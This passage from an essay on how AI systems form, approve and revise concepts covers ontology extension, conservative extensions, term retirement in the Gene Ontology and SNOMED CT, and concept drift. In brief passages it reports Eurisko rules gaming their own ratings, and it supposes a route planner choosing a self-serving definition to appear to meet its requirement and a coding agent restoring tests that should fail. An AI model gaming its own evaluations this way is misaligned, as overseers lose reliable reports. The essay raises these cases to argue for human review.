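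Suppose, for example, that the route planner's engineers judge the concept *Opening* by its effect on the existing score, −(d + 2r). On Monday, with the barge approaching, the planner without the concept takes the 3,300-metre route over bridge b and scores −3,300. With the concept, it takes the 3,000-metre route, which includes 500 metres of road without a cycle track, and scores −4,000. The concept can never raise this score, because the planner already chooses the highest-scoring route. A program that kept only concepts that raised the score would therefore discard *Opening*.

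Cao and Yang suggest using easier substitutes for the real test, such as how much a concept compresses the available data or improves predictions on data held back from training. The system would correct these estimates as real outcomes arrived. It would also keep some apparently useless concepts for a while, in case later tasks need them, and remove those that never help.

Substitute measures of a concept's usefulness can be manipulated. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb, including the ones for judging which ideas to pursue, and some rules earned high ratings by getting themselves credited with successes they had not produced. Lenat's earlier program AM had seemed to discover many mathematical concepts by making random changes to small programs. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this success came from the notation, in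 which random changes often produced something meaningful. Cao and Yang therefore want to test a concept by removing it and seeing whether performance suffers.

The verifier gap is narrower when someone has already stated a requirement, and widest for concepts that nobody has asked for. The planner's owners, for example, know why they want *Opening* and can check whether cyclists still arrive at shut barriers.

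### Does any current system invent concepts unaided?

Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics and has no concept of number. They ask whether the model would form the concept "number" and keep it for later use, and answer, "No current system does this."

Cao and Yang describe a partial exception in a footnote. The program DreamCoder solves small programming tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, adds them to a library as named functions and uses that library on later tasks. Another program, Stitch, extracts such functions from large collections of code. Cao and Yang say that both programs work within formal languages, on tasks and tests that people supplied.

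Another limitation, which matters more for requirements, is that the functions these programs name are only abbreviations. If the planner's map included heights, a library-learning program might detect that many rules divide a difference in height by a length, and name that calculation "steepness". Like the expected stock in Jackson's inventory example, the name would only stand for a calculation. Library learning can shorten an impractically long rule, but it can't derive bridge openings from a street map.

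*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that starts with only the basic rules of propositional logic, which governs words such as "if" and "not", and has no theorem library or human proofs to learn from. It discovers theorems and uses them to prove others. A stored theorem can shorten many later proofs, but it adds no new word to the logic's vocabulary.

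The system that Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* comes closer to Cao and Yang's thought experiment. It tackles a famous episode in the history of mathematics, which began in 1758 when Leonhard Euler conjectured that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole. Attempts to explain such exceptions helped lead to homology, an algebraic method of describing holes and counting them with Betti numbers.

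The system receives matrices that record how the corners, edges and triangles of various surfaces fit together, and it can use some linear algebra. It makes conjectures, tries to prove them, and uses the results and a changing set of examples to decide what to try next. Its task was to find two definitions of Euler's quantity and relate them. It succeeded, and a version without a language model can too. The system identified Betti numbers significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable than when they didn't. Commercial language models did poorly on a similar problem, even though their training had covered the relevant mathematics.

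This system arrived at a concept that nobody had given it, so Cao and Yang's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of concept formation. But the researchers had chosen data from which Betti numbers can be calculated, and they could recognise the result because mathematicians already had the concept. It still seems right to make the narrower claim that no system has been shown to invent concepts across many fields and decide for itself which are worth keeping.

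The AI mathematics of autumn 2026 mostly supports the narrower claim. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Both the question and the program that checked the answer were fixed in advance. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument uses very long chains of theta lifts, an established construction in number theory, and other known tools. Cao and Yang would call this composition, although a new way of combining old tools can become a concept itself if other people reuse it.

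The proof also illustrates the verifier gap. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed every machine check. One checker went through 1,484,729 declarations, the formal units that state definitions and theorems, but it would accept a pointless definition as readily as a useful one. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers with the help of AI models, and by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. If the proof contains a valuable new concept, people may notice it only when they try to explain or shorten the argument.

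De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. The theorem is still proved without that insight. Their standard suits concepts better than proofs, at least concepts that people will use to state requirements, because people can't state a requirement using a concept they don't understand.

Ten days after Alpöge's announcement, Aggarwal and colleagues still maintained in a new version of their paper that AI had not independently produced a new, understandable concept as significant as homology. But a few months without one is weak evidence. Henri Poincaré proved the corrected formula 137 years after Euler's conjecture, and by Cao and Yang's own argument, today's judges might not recognise such a concept yet.

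### Filling holes in two real ontologies

Ontology engineers usually have an easier problem, because they start from a list of competency questions. Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026), in *OntoExtend*, gave this work to language models, using a pipeline with three parts:

1. The retriever turns every class and property in the ontology into a short record of its name, description and links. For each new question, it finds the 20 records closest in meaning. This keeps the input small, since one of the test ontologies had a part that was 75,000 tokens long.
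2. The extender gives the question and these records to a language model, which has to reuse existing elements and write whatever is missing. A program checks the result for syntax and house rules, and retries or flags anything that fails.
3. The integrator removes duplicates and adds the new fragment to the ontology.

To test the pipeline, the researchers deleted randomly chosen classes from two ontologies, along with their subclasses and any properties that referred to them. They then wrote 39 questions about what the deleted parts had been for. Twenty concerned Onto-DESIDE, an ontology from an EU project on the circular economy, and 19 concerned an internal manufacturing ontology at the engineering company Bosch. The models were OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-5.

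The extensions did very well on the formal tests. For every question and both models, two engineers could write a query that retrieved an answer from the extended ontology. An automatic scanner found no serious new modelling faults, and in every setting fewer than 4% of the added elements were unnecessary.

Six other engineers, three for each ontology, then rated the fragments from 1 to 5.

| Ontology | Model | Correctness | Completeness |
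|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | o1-preview | 4.91 | 4.56 |
| Bosch | GPT-5 | 4.96 | 4.54 |
| EU project | o1-preview | 3.69 | 3.11 |
| EU project | GPT-5 | 3.66 | 2.94 |

A 3 for correctness means the syntax is right but the meaning is wrong, and a 4 means the fragment is correct but doesn't fully capture the intent of the question. A 3 for completeness means an engineer would have to change 11–25% of the fragment. The EU fragments therefore needed real work, although all had passed the query test. Engineers found new classes with no link to the rest of the ontology, names that were too specific, and restrictions that gave a concept the wrong meaning. The query test can show that the necessary terms exist, but it misses many errors in how they fit together.

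Lippolis and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ontologies to the questions. At Bosch, domain experts and ontology engineers had written the questions together and already settled the main modelling choices, whereas the EU questions left those choices to the model. This is plausible, but the two settings also differed in their prompts, ontology languages and raters, so the study can't isolate the effect of the questions.

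Testing on deleted concepts is useful because a good answer is known to exist, but it makes the task easier than real extension. Somebody had already judged each concept worth having, so the study didn't test whether the pipeline can tell useful concepts from useless ones. Every question concerned something missing, so the results don't show how often the models would add a concept when the ontology needed none. The rest of the ontology had also been developed with the deleted classes in place, so its names and patterns gave clues about what was missing.

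The models might also have seen the EU ontology during training, since it was public. That can't explain the best results, because the Bosch ontology was private and its ratings were higher.

The study also tested each fragment separately, so it does not show whether hundreds of additions would remain consistent with one another. As with the earlier checks on competency questions, a new class could pass every test even if there is no data for it.

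### New conditions for old concepts

A system can learn a lot from experience without adding any concepts. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that uses old maintenance logs to repair simulated factories. One log might record that machine B stopped after machine A was destroyed, and another that C stopped after B was destroyed. A language model proposes general rules from such records, for example that if a machine has stopped and has no incoming material, the machine that supplies it may be broken. A second program checks each rule against the records and, during a repair, checks the model's explanations and actions against current readings.

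On the largest factories, OntoAct repaired 90% of the faults, compared with 65% for the next-best method, and made 1.6 failed repairs per fault instead of 17.8. One type of fault, in which a machine was set to make the wrong product, never appeared in the logs. OntoAct repaired 11 of the 12 faults of this type in the largest factories. An agent could repair them by ruling out the recorded causes, without identifying the new one, because replacing a machine also restored its settings.

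However, OntoAct's entity types, relations and observable attributes are fixed before it reads any logs. It learns facts and the conditions under which its rules apply, but no new concepts. Its checking program also rejects any explanation that refers to an attribute outside the fixed list. If a machine failed because it was vibrating and vibration was not on the list, the program would reject the correct explanation. Lee and colleagues leave learning new types and relations to future work.

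### Who should approve a new concept

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) outlines a cycle for extending an ontology that business agents use. Agents encounter concepts that the ontology lacks (discovery), the system drafts additions for those that recur (proposal), domain experts accept or reject the drafts (validation), and the system merges accepted additions and records where they came from (integration). Nobody has tested this cycle, and Tuan and Sanyal had not built it. Their 1,800 experimental runs measured only the effect of giving models an existing ontology.

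In those runs, the ontology helped on average, but Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.81 to 0.50 on a question about the "combined ratio", a standard insurance measure. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added material displaced what the model already knew. If so, an unnecessary concept can make answers worse, and engineers should compare results with and without a concept before deciding whether to keep it.

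The proposal step would also miss some important concepts, because it proposes a concept only after it recurs. The compression test has the same bias, since it rejects a 20-bit concept that saves five bits on a single task, no matter how important that task is. "Evacuation route" might matter on one day in ten years. People must therefore be able to propose a concept because a requirement can't be expressed without it, even if it saves no bits elsewhere.

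Domain experts are a sensible choice for validation, but approving *Opening* would take several kinds of knowledge. The planner's owners and some cyclists can say whether the definition covers what they care about. An ontology engineer can check how it fits with the existing concepts. Reviewers of the *OntoExtend* fragments found faults of this kind that the formal tests had missed. The bridge keepers know whether their data can show when the barriers shut. All of these reviewers should see borderline cases as well as the concept's name.

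A system should not make the final decision on whether to keep a concept that its own performance will depend on. Suppose the barriers are shut for six minutes but the deck is fully raised for only two. A planner that defined an opening as the time when the deck is fully raised would report a closure of two minutes instead of six, and could appear to meet its requirement while cyclists waited. Cao and Yang similarly warn that a system able to revise its own standards could drift from its original objectives, and they want human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

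Some new names need less review than this. If a function only shortens a program's internal calculations, the program can use the compression test to decide whether to keep or delete it, because a mistake only wastes time. But people should review the function before they let a rule or reward refer to it.

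## Changing a vocabulary without breaking what depends on it

By the time the route planner's owners approve the concept *Opening*, much already depends on the planner's old vocabulary. The utility function reads lengths and road types, an import program fills in the map, another program reports how far people cycle each month, and tests check the recommendations. Changing the vocabulary can break any of these, including any the engineers have forgotten.

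### Evolution and versioning

Database researchers distinguish two ways to handle a schema change. With *schema evolution*, engineers change the schema of a database that already holds data, and every program then uses the new schema to access old and new data. With *schema versioning*, the earlier schemas remain available, and a program can access all the data through any version.

Noy and Klein argue that this distinction between evolution and versioning fails for ontologies. A company that owns a database usually controls the programs that use it, so it can switch them all to a new schema at once. People who publish an ontology don't have this control, because others download it, build their own ontologies on it and keep using the version they have. As Flouris and colleagues point out, designers can't know who uses which part of their ontology or why, so they can't predict what a change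 will break. Because old versions stay in use whether or not anyone planned for it, Noy and Klein treat evolution and versioning as a single task.

People also use an ontology itself as data. A database query usually returns rows, but someone might query an ontology for the kinds of bridge there are, and the answer comes from the ontology's concepts. Changing those concepts can change the answer even if every stored row stays the same. A change to one axiom can also alter conclusions about things whose records nobody has touched.

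SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that hospitals use to code patient records, shows how versions accumulate. Its international edition comes out every month, but the US National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2026) publishes the American edition only in March and September. NLM based the September 2026 edition on the international content from July. By the end of October, it was offering the November international edition, so a hospital with the newest American edition was four monthly releases behind.

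### What a change does to existing data

Noy and Klein classify changes by their effect on instance data, the facts recorded about individual things.

- An *information-preserving* change leaves every recorded fact valid. Adding *Opening* is an example, because no existing record mentions it.
- A *translatable* change keeps every fact as long as a program rewrites some of them. Suppose each bridge record holds the name and phone number of the bridge's keeper, and the engineers move these into a new concept, BridgeKeeper. Nothing disappears if a program creates a keeper for every bridge and copies the details across.
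- A *lossy* change may destroy facts. If the engineers delete the concept Bridge, the Magere Brug can stay on the map as a stretch of route, but its record no longer shows that it is a bridge.

The way engineers carry out a change can decide whether it loses data. In Noy and Klein's example, an ontology records speed limits for roads, and its designers want to record them for all thoroughfares, a broader concept that includes roads. If they move the property up to the broader concept in one operation, a road with a limit of 30 km/h keeps that value, because every road is a thoroughfare. If they instead delete the property from roads and then add it to thoroughfares, the resulting ontology is the same, but the deletion erases every recorded speed limit and the new field is empty.

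Adding the property to thoroughfares *before* deleting it from roads would also have saved the data, since there would always have been somewhere to store each road's limit. But engineers who have to order every small step themselves will sometimes get it wrong. A tool that offers the whole move as a composite operation removes that risk.

This is also why it helps to keep a log. In *traced* evolution, people have a record of the operations that led from one version to the next, and a program can work out what each did to the data, while in *untraced* evolution they have only the two versions. Someone comparing the two traffic ontologies would find that roads had lost a property called "speed limit" and thoroughfares had gained one with the same name. It is probably the same property, but it could be a new one that records advisory limits. Published ontologies often come without a log, so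 Noy and Klein want programs that find the likely matches between versions.

Comparing the text of two versions, as is usual for software, works badly for ontologies because reordering the axioms changes the text but not the meaning. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2016) surveys research on a better method, the *logical difference*, which treats two versions as the same if they have the same consequences in the part of the vocabulary the user cares about.

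### Four kinds of compatibility

Noy and Klein list four things that a new version might preserve. The examples are for the route planner.

| What the new version preserves | Condition | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance data | Every recorded fact survives | Deleting the speed limits |
| Query answers | A query returns at least everything it returned before | Renaming CycleTrack, so that an old query for cycle tracks finds nothing |
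| Consequences | Every conclusion that followed before still follows | Dropping the axiom "every bridge crosses at least one canal" |
| Consistency | The new version contains no contradiction | Adding "nothing is both a road and a cycle track" when the map labels one street as both |

Each program needs a different mix of these. The monthly report reads recorded lengths, so it needs the data. A program that infers which canals run under which bridges needs the consequences. Breaking compatibility can be the right decision. If the city builds a bridge over a railway, the axiom about canals becomes false and must be removed, even if a program relied on it.

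A change can satisfy all four conditions and still cause trouble. According to *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), SNOMED International raised the maximum length of a concept's description from 255 characters to 4,096 in July 2026. No existing description changed, but the organisation warned that the new limit could disrupt software built for the old one. It planned to publish the first longer descriptions in August. The four conditions also can't detect a change in a term's meaning if its name and axioms stay the same.

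The condition on consequences ensures that old conclusions are not lost. In ordinary logic, adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, so a change that only adds axioms always satisfies this condition. But such a change can produce new conclusions about old terms, and engineers need a different test for those.

### Conservative extensions

Suppose T₁ is the old ontology and T₂ is T₁ plus some additions. T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if every statement that follows from T₂ and uses only T₁'s vocabulary already followed from T₁. Someone who uses only the old vocabulary can then draw exactly the same conclusions as before.

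A pure definition of a new word, such as defining a *canal bridge* as a bridge that crosses a canal, always passes this test. Botoeva and colleagues prove the general result as follows. If a statement in the old vocabulary did not follow from the old ontology, then the old ontology has a model in which the statement is false. In that model, we can apply the new word to exactly the things that fit its definition, so that the model satisfies the definition. The old words still apply to the same things as before, so the statement is still false. It therefore doesn't follow from the extended ontology either.

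Additions that aren't definitions can fail the test even if they look harmless. Suppose the planner's ontology already has the concept Obstacle, for things like roadworks that cyclists can't get past. Two engineers then start using a new term, "raised structure". One is tidying up the map and adds "every bridge is a raised structure". The other is extending the planner to boats and adds "every raised structure is an obstacle". Together these imply that every bridge is an obstacle, although both terms are old and nothing in the old ontology connected them. If the planner keeps cyclists away from obstacles, it will stop sending them over bridges.

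Each axiom passes the test by itself. With only the first, "raised structure" could apply to everything, and with only the second, it could apply to nothing, so neither alone forces any new conclusion about bridges or obstacles. Two engineers who each checked only their own axiom would find no problem.

This can happen because the two additions share a new word. Botoeva and colleagues describe a property of some logics called robustness under joins. In a logic with this property, two additions that are each conservative and share only old words are also conservative together. The description logics ALC and EL have the property, but ALCH, which extends ALC with statements that one relation is a special case of another, does not. Engineers working in ALC or EL can therefore check additions separately if they share no new words, and should otherwise check them together.

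The result of the test also depends on the language used to state conclusions. In another example from the survey, the original ontology includes "every human eats something". The extension introduces the word "food" and adds "every human eats some food" and "any food that is a plant is vegetarian". It now follows that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. ALC can express this conclusion, so the extension isn't conservative in ALC. EL can express "and" and "some" but not "only", and in EL the same extension is conservative. If engineers wrote an ontology in EL but let the planner's rules use "only", a check in EL would miss a change that affects those rules.

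#### How hard the test is

Later papers extended the survey's results to other languages. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) covers larger parts of first-order logic. *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) covers Horn logics, which rule out conclusions of the form "this or that". Jung and colleagues also settled the case of ALCO in their 2021 work on separating examples. In the table, Exp, 2Exp and 3Exp again stand for worst-case times with one, two and three exponentials.

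| Language | Difficulty of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EL without circular definitions | Polynomial time | Botoeva and colleagues |
| EL | Exp | Botoeva and colleagues |
| ALC, with or without counting and inverse relations | 2Exp | Botoeva and colleagues |
| Horn logics between ELI and ELHIF⊥ | 2Exp | Jung and colleagues (2020) |
| Guarded fragment with only two variables | 2Exp | Jung and colleagues (2017) |
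| ALCO (ALC with names for individual things) | 3Exp | Jung and colleagues |
| ALCQIO (ALC with counting, inverse relations and names) | Undecidable | Botoeva and colleagues |
| Full guarded fragment, full two-variable fragment | Undecidable | Jung and colleagues (2017) |

The easiest case, and one of the most useful, is comparing ontologies that use EL or something close to it and have no circular definitions. Many biomedical ontologies, including SNOMED CT, fit this description. Any logical difference between two such ontologies shows up in a statement with a single concept name on one side. A tool called CEX can therefore give the engineer a finite list of affected names, although the number of new conclusions may be infinite. The shortest statement that reveals a difference can still be exponentially long, so the engineer may learn which name has changed without finding a readable explanation.

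A stronger version of the test requires that every model of the old ontology can become a model of the new one by changing only what the *new* words apply to. An extension that passes is safe whatever language people later use for their conclusions, but this version is undecidable even for EL. Pure definitions always pass, so a team that wants this guarantee without running a test can restrict itself to definitions.

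Another version concerns stored data. Engineers choose which words the data and the queries may each use, then require every query to return the same answers before and after the change, whatever the data. In an example from a 2020 paper by Jung and colleagues, an ontology states that every PhD student has a professor as an adviser, and the data records that Mary advises John, a PhD student. Mary might not be a professor, because John could have a second adviser. Adding the axiom that nobody has more than one adviser introduces no new words, but a query for professors now returns Mary.

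### When a new conclusion is the purpose of the change

A definition of *Opening* should be a conservative extension, because defining the word should not by itself change what anyone concludes about roads or bridges. But the owners wanted the planner to behave differently. Its recommendations concern routes, which it could already describe without the concept, so they would stay the same if the whole change produced no new conclusions about routes.

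Suppose the ontology has a concept *PermittedRoute* and the axiom "every route on the map is permitted". The engineers add *Opening* and a new rule that no permitted route goes over a bridge that is about to open. This passes the test because, if no bridge is ever about to open, all the axioms hold and the old words can apply to the same things as before.

But the axioms now imply that no bridge on any route is ever about to open. As soon as the bridge keepers' data feed reports an opening at bridge b, the planner has a contradiction. The engineers have to weaken the old axiom to "every route on the map is permitted unless it goes over a bridge that is about to open". The new version no longer contains all of the old one, so it isn't an extension of any kind. The engineers have deliberately given up the old conclusion that every route is permitted.

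With the weaker axiom in place, the rule and Monday's report together imply that the 3,300-metre route over bridge b is not permitted. That statement uses only old words, but what remains of the old ontology does not imply it. The rule and the report are therefore a non-conservative addition, which they must be for the planner to obey the owners.

Engineers could sensibly make such a change in two steps. They would first add the definitions and check that these are conservative. Then they would add the rule, use some sample data to list the new conclusions about old terms, and ask the owners whether they wanted each kind. Only people can make that judgment, because the test can find both "This route is not permitted on Monday at ten past eight", which the owners asked for, and "Every bridge is an obstacle", which they did not.

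### How the Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT retire terms

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do. Biologists use it in *annotations*, statements that link a gene's product to a term and cite the evidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that between November 2022 and July 2025 its editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173, almost a tenth of the vocabulary, leaving 39,906. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) gives a total of 38,560 and links to a file listing the ontology changes in that release. By June the total had fallen to 38,263.

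Some retired terms, such as "Histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus", unnecessarily combined several ideas. Biologists can now represent such a combination by linking simpler terms in a model of a pathway. Other retired terms were in the wrong branch or described experimental results instead of a gene's normal function.

Gene Ontology editors keep retired terms on record instead of deleting them. Under the older instructions in *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, an editor writes "OBSOLETE" before the definition, adds the reason, and enters either a replacement or a list of terms to consider. INCAtools, a collection of ontology software, can still display the record for "ribosomal chaperone activity". According to the record, the term was retired because it described a class of gene products and a biological process rather than a molecular function. The editors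 also stopped merging two terms into one in 2022, and they now retire one term and link it to the other.

Old annotations are harder to deal with. The term "methylated histone binding" recorded that a gene's product binds to a certain kind of histone, one of the proteins that DNA winds around, but not why the binding mattered. New terms distinguish products that write or erase chemical marks on histones from those that read them. No program could have chosen between the new terms from the old term alone, so curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand, which was possible because each annotation cites its evidence.

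Projects that depend on the Gene Ontology divide the work in a similar way. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* uses models of how gene functions evolved, which a program updates every month. The program can handle retired and merged terms automatically, but when the editors add a term, such as "histone chaperone activity", people have to examine the experimental evidence before using it in the models.

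#### What a replacement link promises

Different vocabularies use similar names for links from a retired term to its replacement, but the links can mean different things. In Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date*, "term_replaced_by" means that a program can safely move annotations to the new term, while "consider" means that a person has to choose. In SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*, the link points to the closest useful alternative, which is not equivalent to the old concept and may be less specific. A program that treated SNOMED's links like the Cell Ontology's "term_replaced_by" links could remove detail from patient records without anyone noticing.

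SNOMED has a different link for ambiguous concepts. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* proposes that the replacements together cover everything the old concept could have meant, and that editors create any that don't exist yet. SNOMED International's *Draft Editorial Guidance* says software vendors can use the type of link as a guide to how their customers should update patient records and queries.

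Some retired concepts have no replacement. SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation* allows for outdated concepts that fall into disuse. In July 2026, SNOMED International retired eleven concepts of the form "awaiting a procedure" because they describe administrative situations outside the vocabulary's scope. It did so without linking them to replacements, so hospitals that had used them must decide what to do with the old records.

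Replacements can also be retired. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.16 2024c* (2024), a medical imaging standard, includes an old code for the spine, T-11500, that had been replaced with T-D0146. SNOMED International later retired T-D0146 as ambiguous, so the standard now maps both codes to a third one, for the structure of the vertebral column. Anyone who had followed only the first replacement would have ended up with another retired code.

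#### Notice and staged removal

Both vocabularies try to give users time to prepare for changes. For example, SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2026) announced that editors would revise the concepts for neuroendocrine tumours in the last quarter of the year to match a new edition of the World Health Organization's tumour classification.

SNOMED International is also removing a type of marker it used to attach to the descriptions of retired concepts. In January 2026 it stopped adding these markers and deactivated almost all existing ones, more than 374,000, but left them in the files. It plans to remove them in January 2027 and archive a final copy. The Gene Ontology used a similar schedule when it changed its file addresses. According to Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), the old files would stay in place until July, and the old addresses would then redirect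 where possible until September and then stop working.

SNOMED International also updates some dependent material itself, including its map from SNOMED CT to the disease classification ICD-10. For the July release, it added 84 concepts to the map, updated 58 and retired 54.

### An agent that uses the old terms

These methods come from databases and shared vocabularies. The sources above don't report trying them on an AI agent, so it is an inference that they would work there.

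Suppose Amsterdam converts some roads into cycle streets, where cyclists have priority over cars. The planner's utility function is still −(d + 2r). The 3,000-metre direct route has 500 metres of road without a cycle track (r = 500), and 400 of those metres are now cycle street. The 3,300-metre detour is unaffected.

If the engineers retire "road" and link it to "main road" as its replacement, r falls from 500 to 100 on the direct route. The score rises from −4,000 to −3,200, which beats the detour's −3,300. The planner therefore starts recommending the direct route, even though the formula looks the same and nobody has decided whether to send cyclists down cycle streets.

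A safer method is to keep "road", add "cycle street" as a type of road, and define a main road as any road that is not a cycle street. This is a conservative extension, since "cycle street" could apply to nothing. The planner keeps recommending the detour until the owners decide how to count cycle streets. They may well prefer the direct route, in which case the recommendation changes because of their decision.

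The planner's tests need the same care. One might require the planner to recommend the detour. If the owners decide that cycle streets are as good as cycle tracks, that test *should* fail, and an engineer has to change it. A coding agent that maintains the planner might treat the failure as a bug and restore the old behaviour. Each test should therefore record which version of the vocabulary its expected answer assumes and which requirement it checks.

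Memories are the hardest part, because an agent may have thousands of them. Suppose one reads "this rider complained about the road from junction 12 to junction 15". A program can look up whether that stretch is now a cycle street, so this note can be translated. Another reads "this rider dislikes roads". It doesn't show whether the rider would mind a cycle street, so changing "roads" to "main roads" would be a guess. The agent could keep the note in its old form, with the date and the vocabulary version, and ask the rider when it matters. It would have to ask less often if it had stored the original complaint, for the same reason that curators could repair the histone annotations. An agent that also holds probabilities has to decide how to divide them between the new types of road, which a logical test can't determine.

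| Part of the agent | Step | What people have tried | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and utility function | Keep the old term and add narrower ones | Logicians have proved when additions are conservative, and CEX compares real ontologies | That the check would catch the changes that matter in an agent's behaviour |
| Tests | Review each expected answer that uses a changed term | SNOMED International revises its ICD-10 map with its releases | That engineers could keep up with an agent's tests in the same way |
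| Memories | Migrate automatically only where the stored evidence settles the answer | Gene Ontology curators re-examined over 2,000 annotations | That an agent could recognise which of its own memories need review |
| Access to old versions | Announce changes and remove terms in stages | Both vocabularies do this | That the delay would be acceptable for an agent in constant use |

Before switching versions, the engineers could also run last month's journeys through both and list every recommendation that differs. This doesn't require a decidable logic, and it covers the utility function and the program code as well as the axioms. It would reveal the switch from the detour to the direct route if somebody had made that journey last month. It would miss streets that nobody used, so the engineers would have to add invented journeys for streets whose type has changed.

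## When a word stays the same and its meaning changes

A term's meaning can change even if nobody edits the vocabulary. Suppose the route planner asks riders after each trip whether the route was "safe", and uses their answers to predict which other routes they would call safe. Then fast electric bikes begin to crowd the cycle tracks, and riders answer differently about routes they used to call safe, although the question and the planner's features have not changed.

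The usual name for this is concept drift, but the term means one thing in machine learning and another in ontology research.

### Drift in data

A machine-learning system learns from examples, each with some inputs X and a label y. For the planner, X is the pair of features d and r, and y is "safe" or "not safe". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines concept drift as a change in their joint probability from one time to the next:

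P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y).

Since P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y | X), the change can come from either factor or both. A change in P(X), the mix of inputs, is *virtual drift*. A change in P(y | X), the probability of each label for a given input, is *real drift*. Many researchers use "concept drift" only for real drift, as *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) does.

Suppose riders call 95% of routes on cycle tracks safe, and 40% of routes that use other roads. In January, 30% of journeys use other roads, so riders call 78.5% of all routes safe. In July, tourists setting out from hotels on the edge of the city raise that share to 50%. Because of this virtual drift, the share of "safe" answers falls to 67.5%, although riders use the word exactly as they did in January.

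Now suppose the figure for cycle tracks falls from 95% to 60%. This is real drift, but it still doesn't show that the word has changed its meaning. Because X contains only what the planner measures, P(y | X) changes if the tracks become more dangerous and riders apply their old standard, or if the tracks stay the same and riders become stricter. In the first case the planner lacks a feature, while in the second its owners have to decide which standard they want.

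### Drift in a concept's name, definition or instances

Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011), in *Concept drift and how to identify it*, study concepts recorded in ontologies and similar systems. They divide a concept's meaning into its *label* (the name), its *intension* (the definition and properties) and its *extension* (the things it applies to). Any of these can drift, and all three did in their main example, the European Union. Its label was once "European Community", its intension grew from an economic arrangement into a political union, and its extension went from 25 member states to 27 in 2007.

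If we treat the EU as one concept throughout, we can measure its stability by the ratio of new members to old ones. Ten states joined the existing 15 between 1995 and 2004, a ratio of 0.67. Two more joined the existing 25 in 2007, a ratio of 0.08. A *shift* is a more drastic change, in which part of a concept's old meaning now fits a different concept better. Wang, Schlobach and Klein say that the six founding members now resemble the concept "Central European states" more than they resemble "EU country".

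We can also treat each version as a separate concept and link it to the most similar concept in the next version. The more similar the two are, the stronger the link. If the name, definition and instances have different closest matches, the concept has *split*.

Wang, Schlobach and Klein tried these measures on a political ontology, a legal one, three biomedical ones and DBpedia, a general-purpose ontology. In three of the four case studies, subject experts confirmed that some of the results were useful, though the researchers don't present this as a formal evaluation.

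A concept's instances can change while its definition stays the same. "Government of the Netherlands" referred to different people in 1999 and 2009, but the definition of a government had not changed. A definition can also change while the instances stay the same. In Noy and Klein's traffic ontology, the definition of "bridge" changes when it has to include the boaters' view of a bridge as an obstacle. Amsterdam still has the same bridges, so anyone who compared only the instances would find no drift.

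Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, object that only the change to "bridge" counts as concept drift. The set of living pigs changes whenever a pig is born or slaughtered, but we would not say that the concept of a pig has drifted. For a concept to drift, they also require the core of its definition to stay the same. A wife in the sixteenth century was a woman married to someone, as now, but people associated the word more with status and children than with romantic love, so the concept has drifted. "Cute" once meant "clever", which is a different concept, so that change is not drift.

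This narrower definition is more useful for deciding when to rewrite a rule. A rule about governments can stay the same after an election, but a rule that sends traffic over bridges needs review once "traffic" includes boats. Fokkens and colleagues accept an exception for concepts partly defined by their members, like the EU.

### What drift detectors miss

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a system's predictions with the labels that arrive later and raise an alarm if errors increase, but errors are only indirect evidence of drift. Suppose the planner predicts "safe" for every cycle track, and half its journeys are in the north of the city. In winter, riders reject 20% of the northern routes because of ice and none of the southern ones. In spring the ice melts, electric bikes arrive in the south, and the two figures swap. The error rate is 10% in both seasons, although the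 relation between location and safety has reversed. According to a summary of formal results in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), no method that uses only a model's errors can detect every real drift.

Comparing old inputs with new ones requires no labels, but it can't detect real drift if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic a monitor computes from the inputs is a function of X, so if P(X) hasn't changed, neither has the statistic's distribution. If riders change their standard for "safe" but keep making the same journeys, d and r won't reflect the change.

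Both kinds of detector also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that PSI, a common measure of change, raised alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 samples when nothing had changed. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms but made some detectors miss more real changes.

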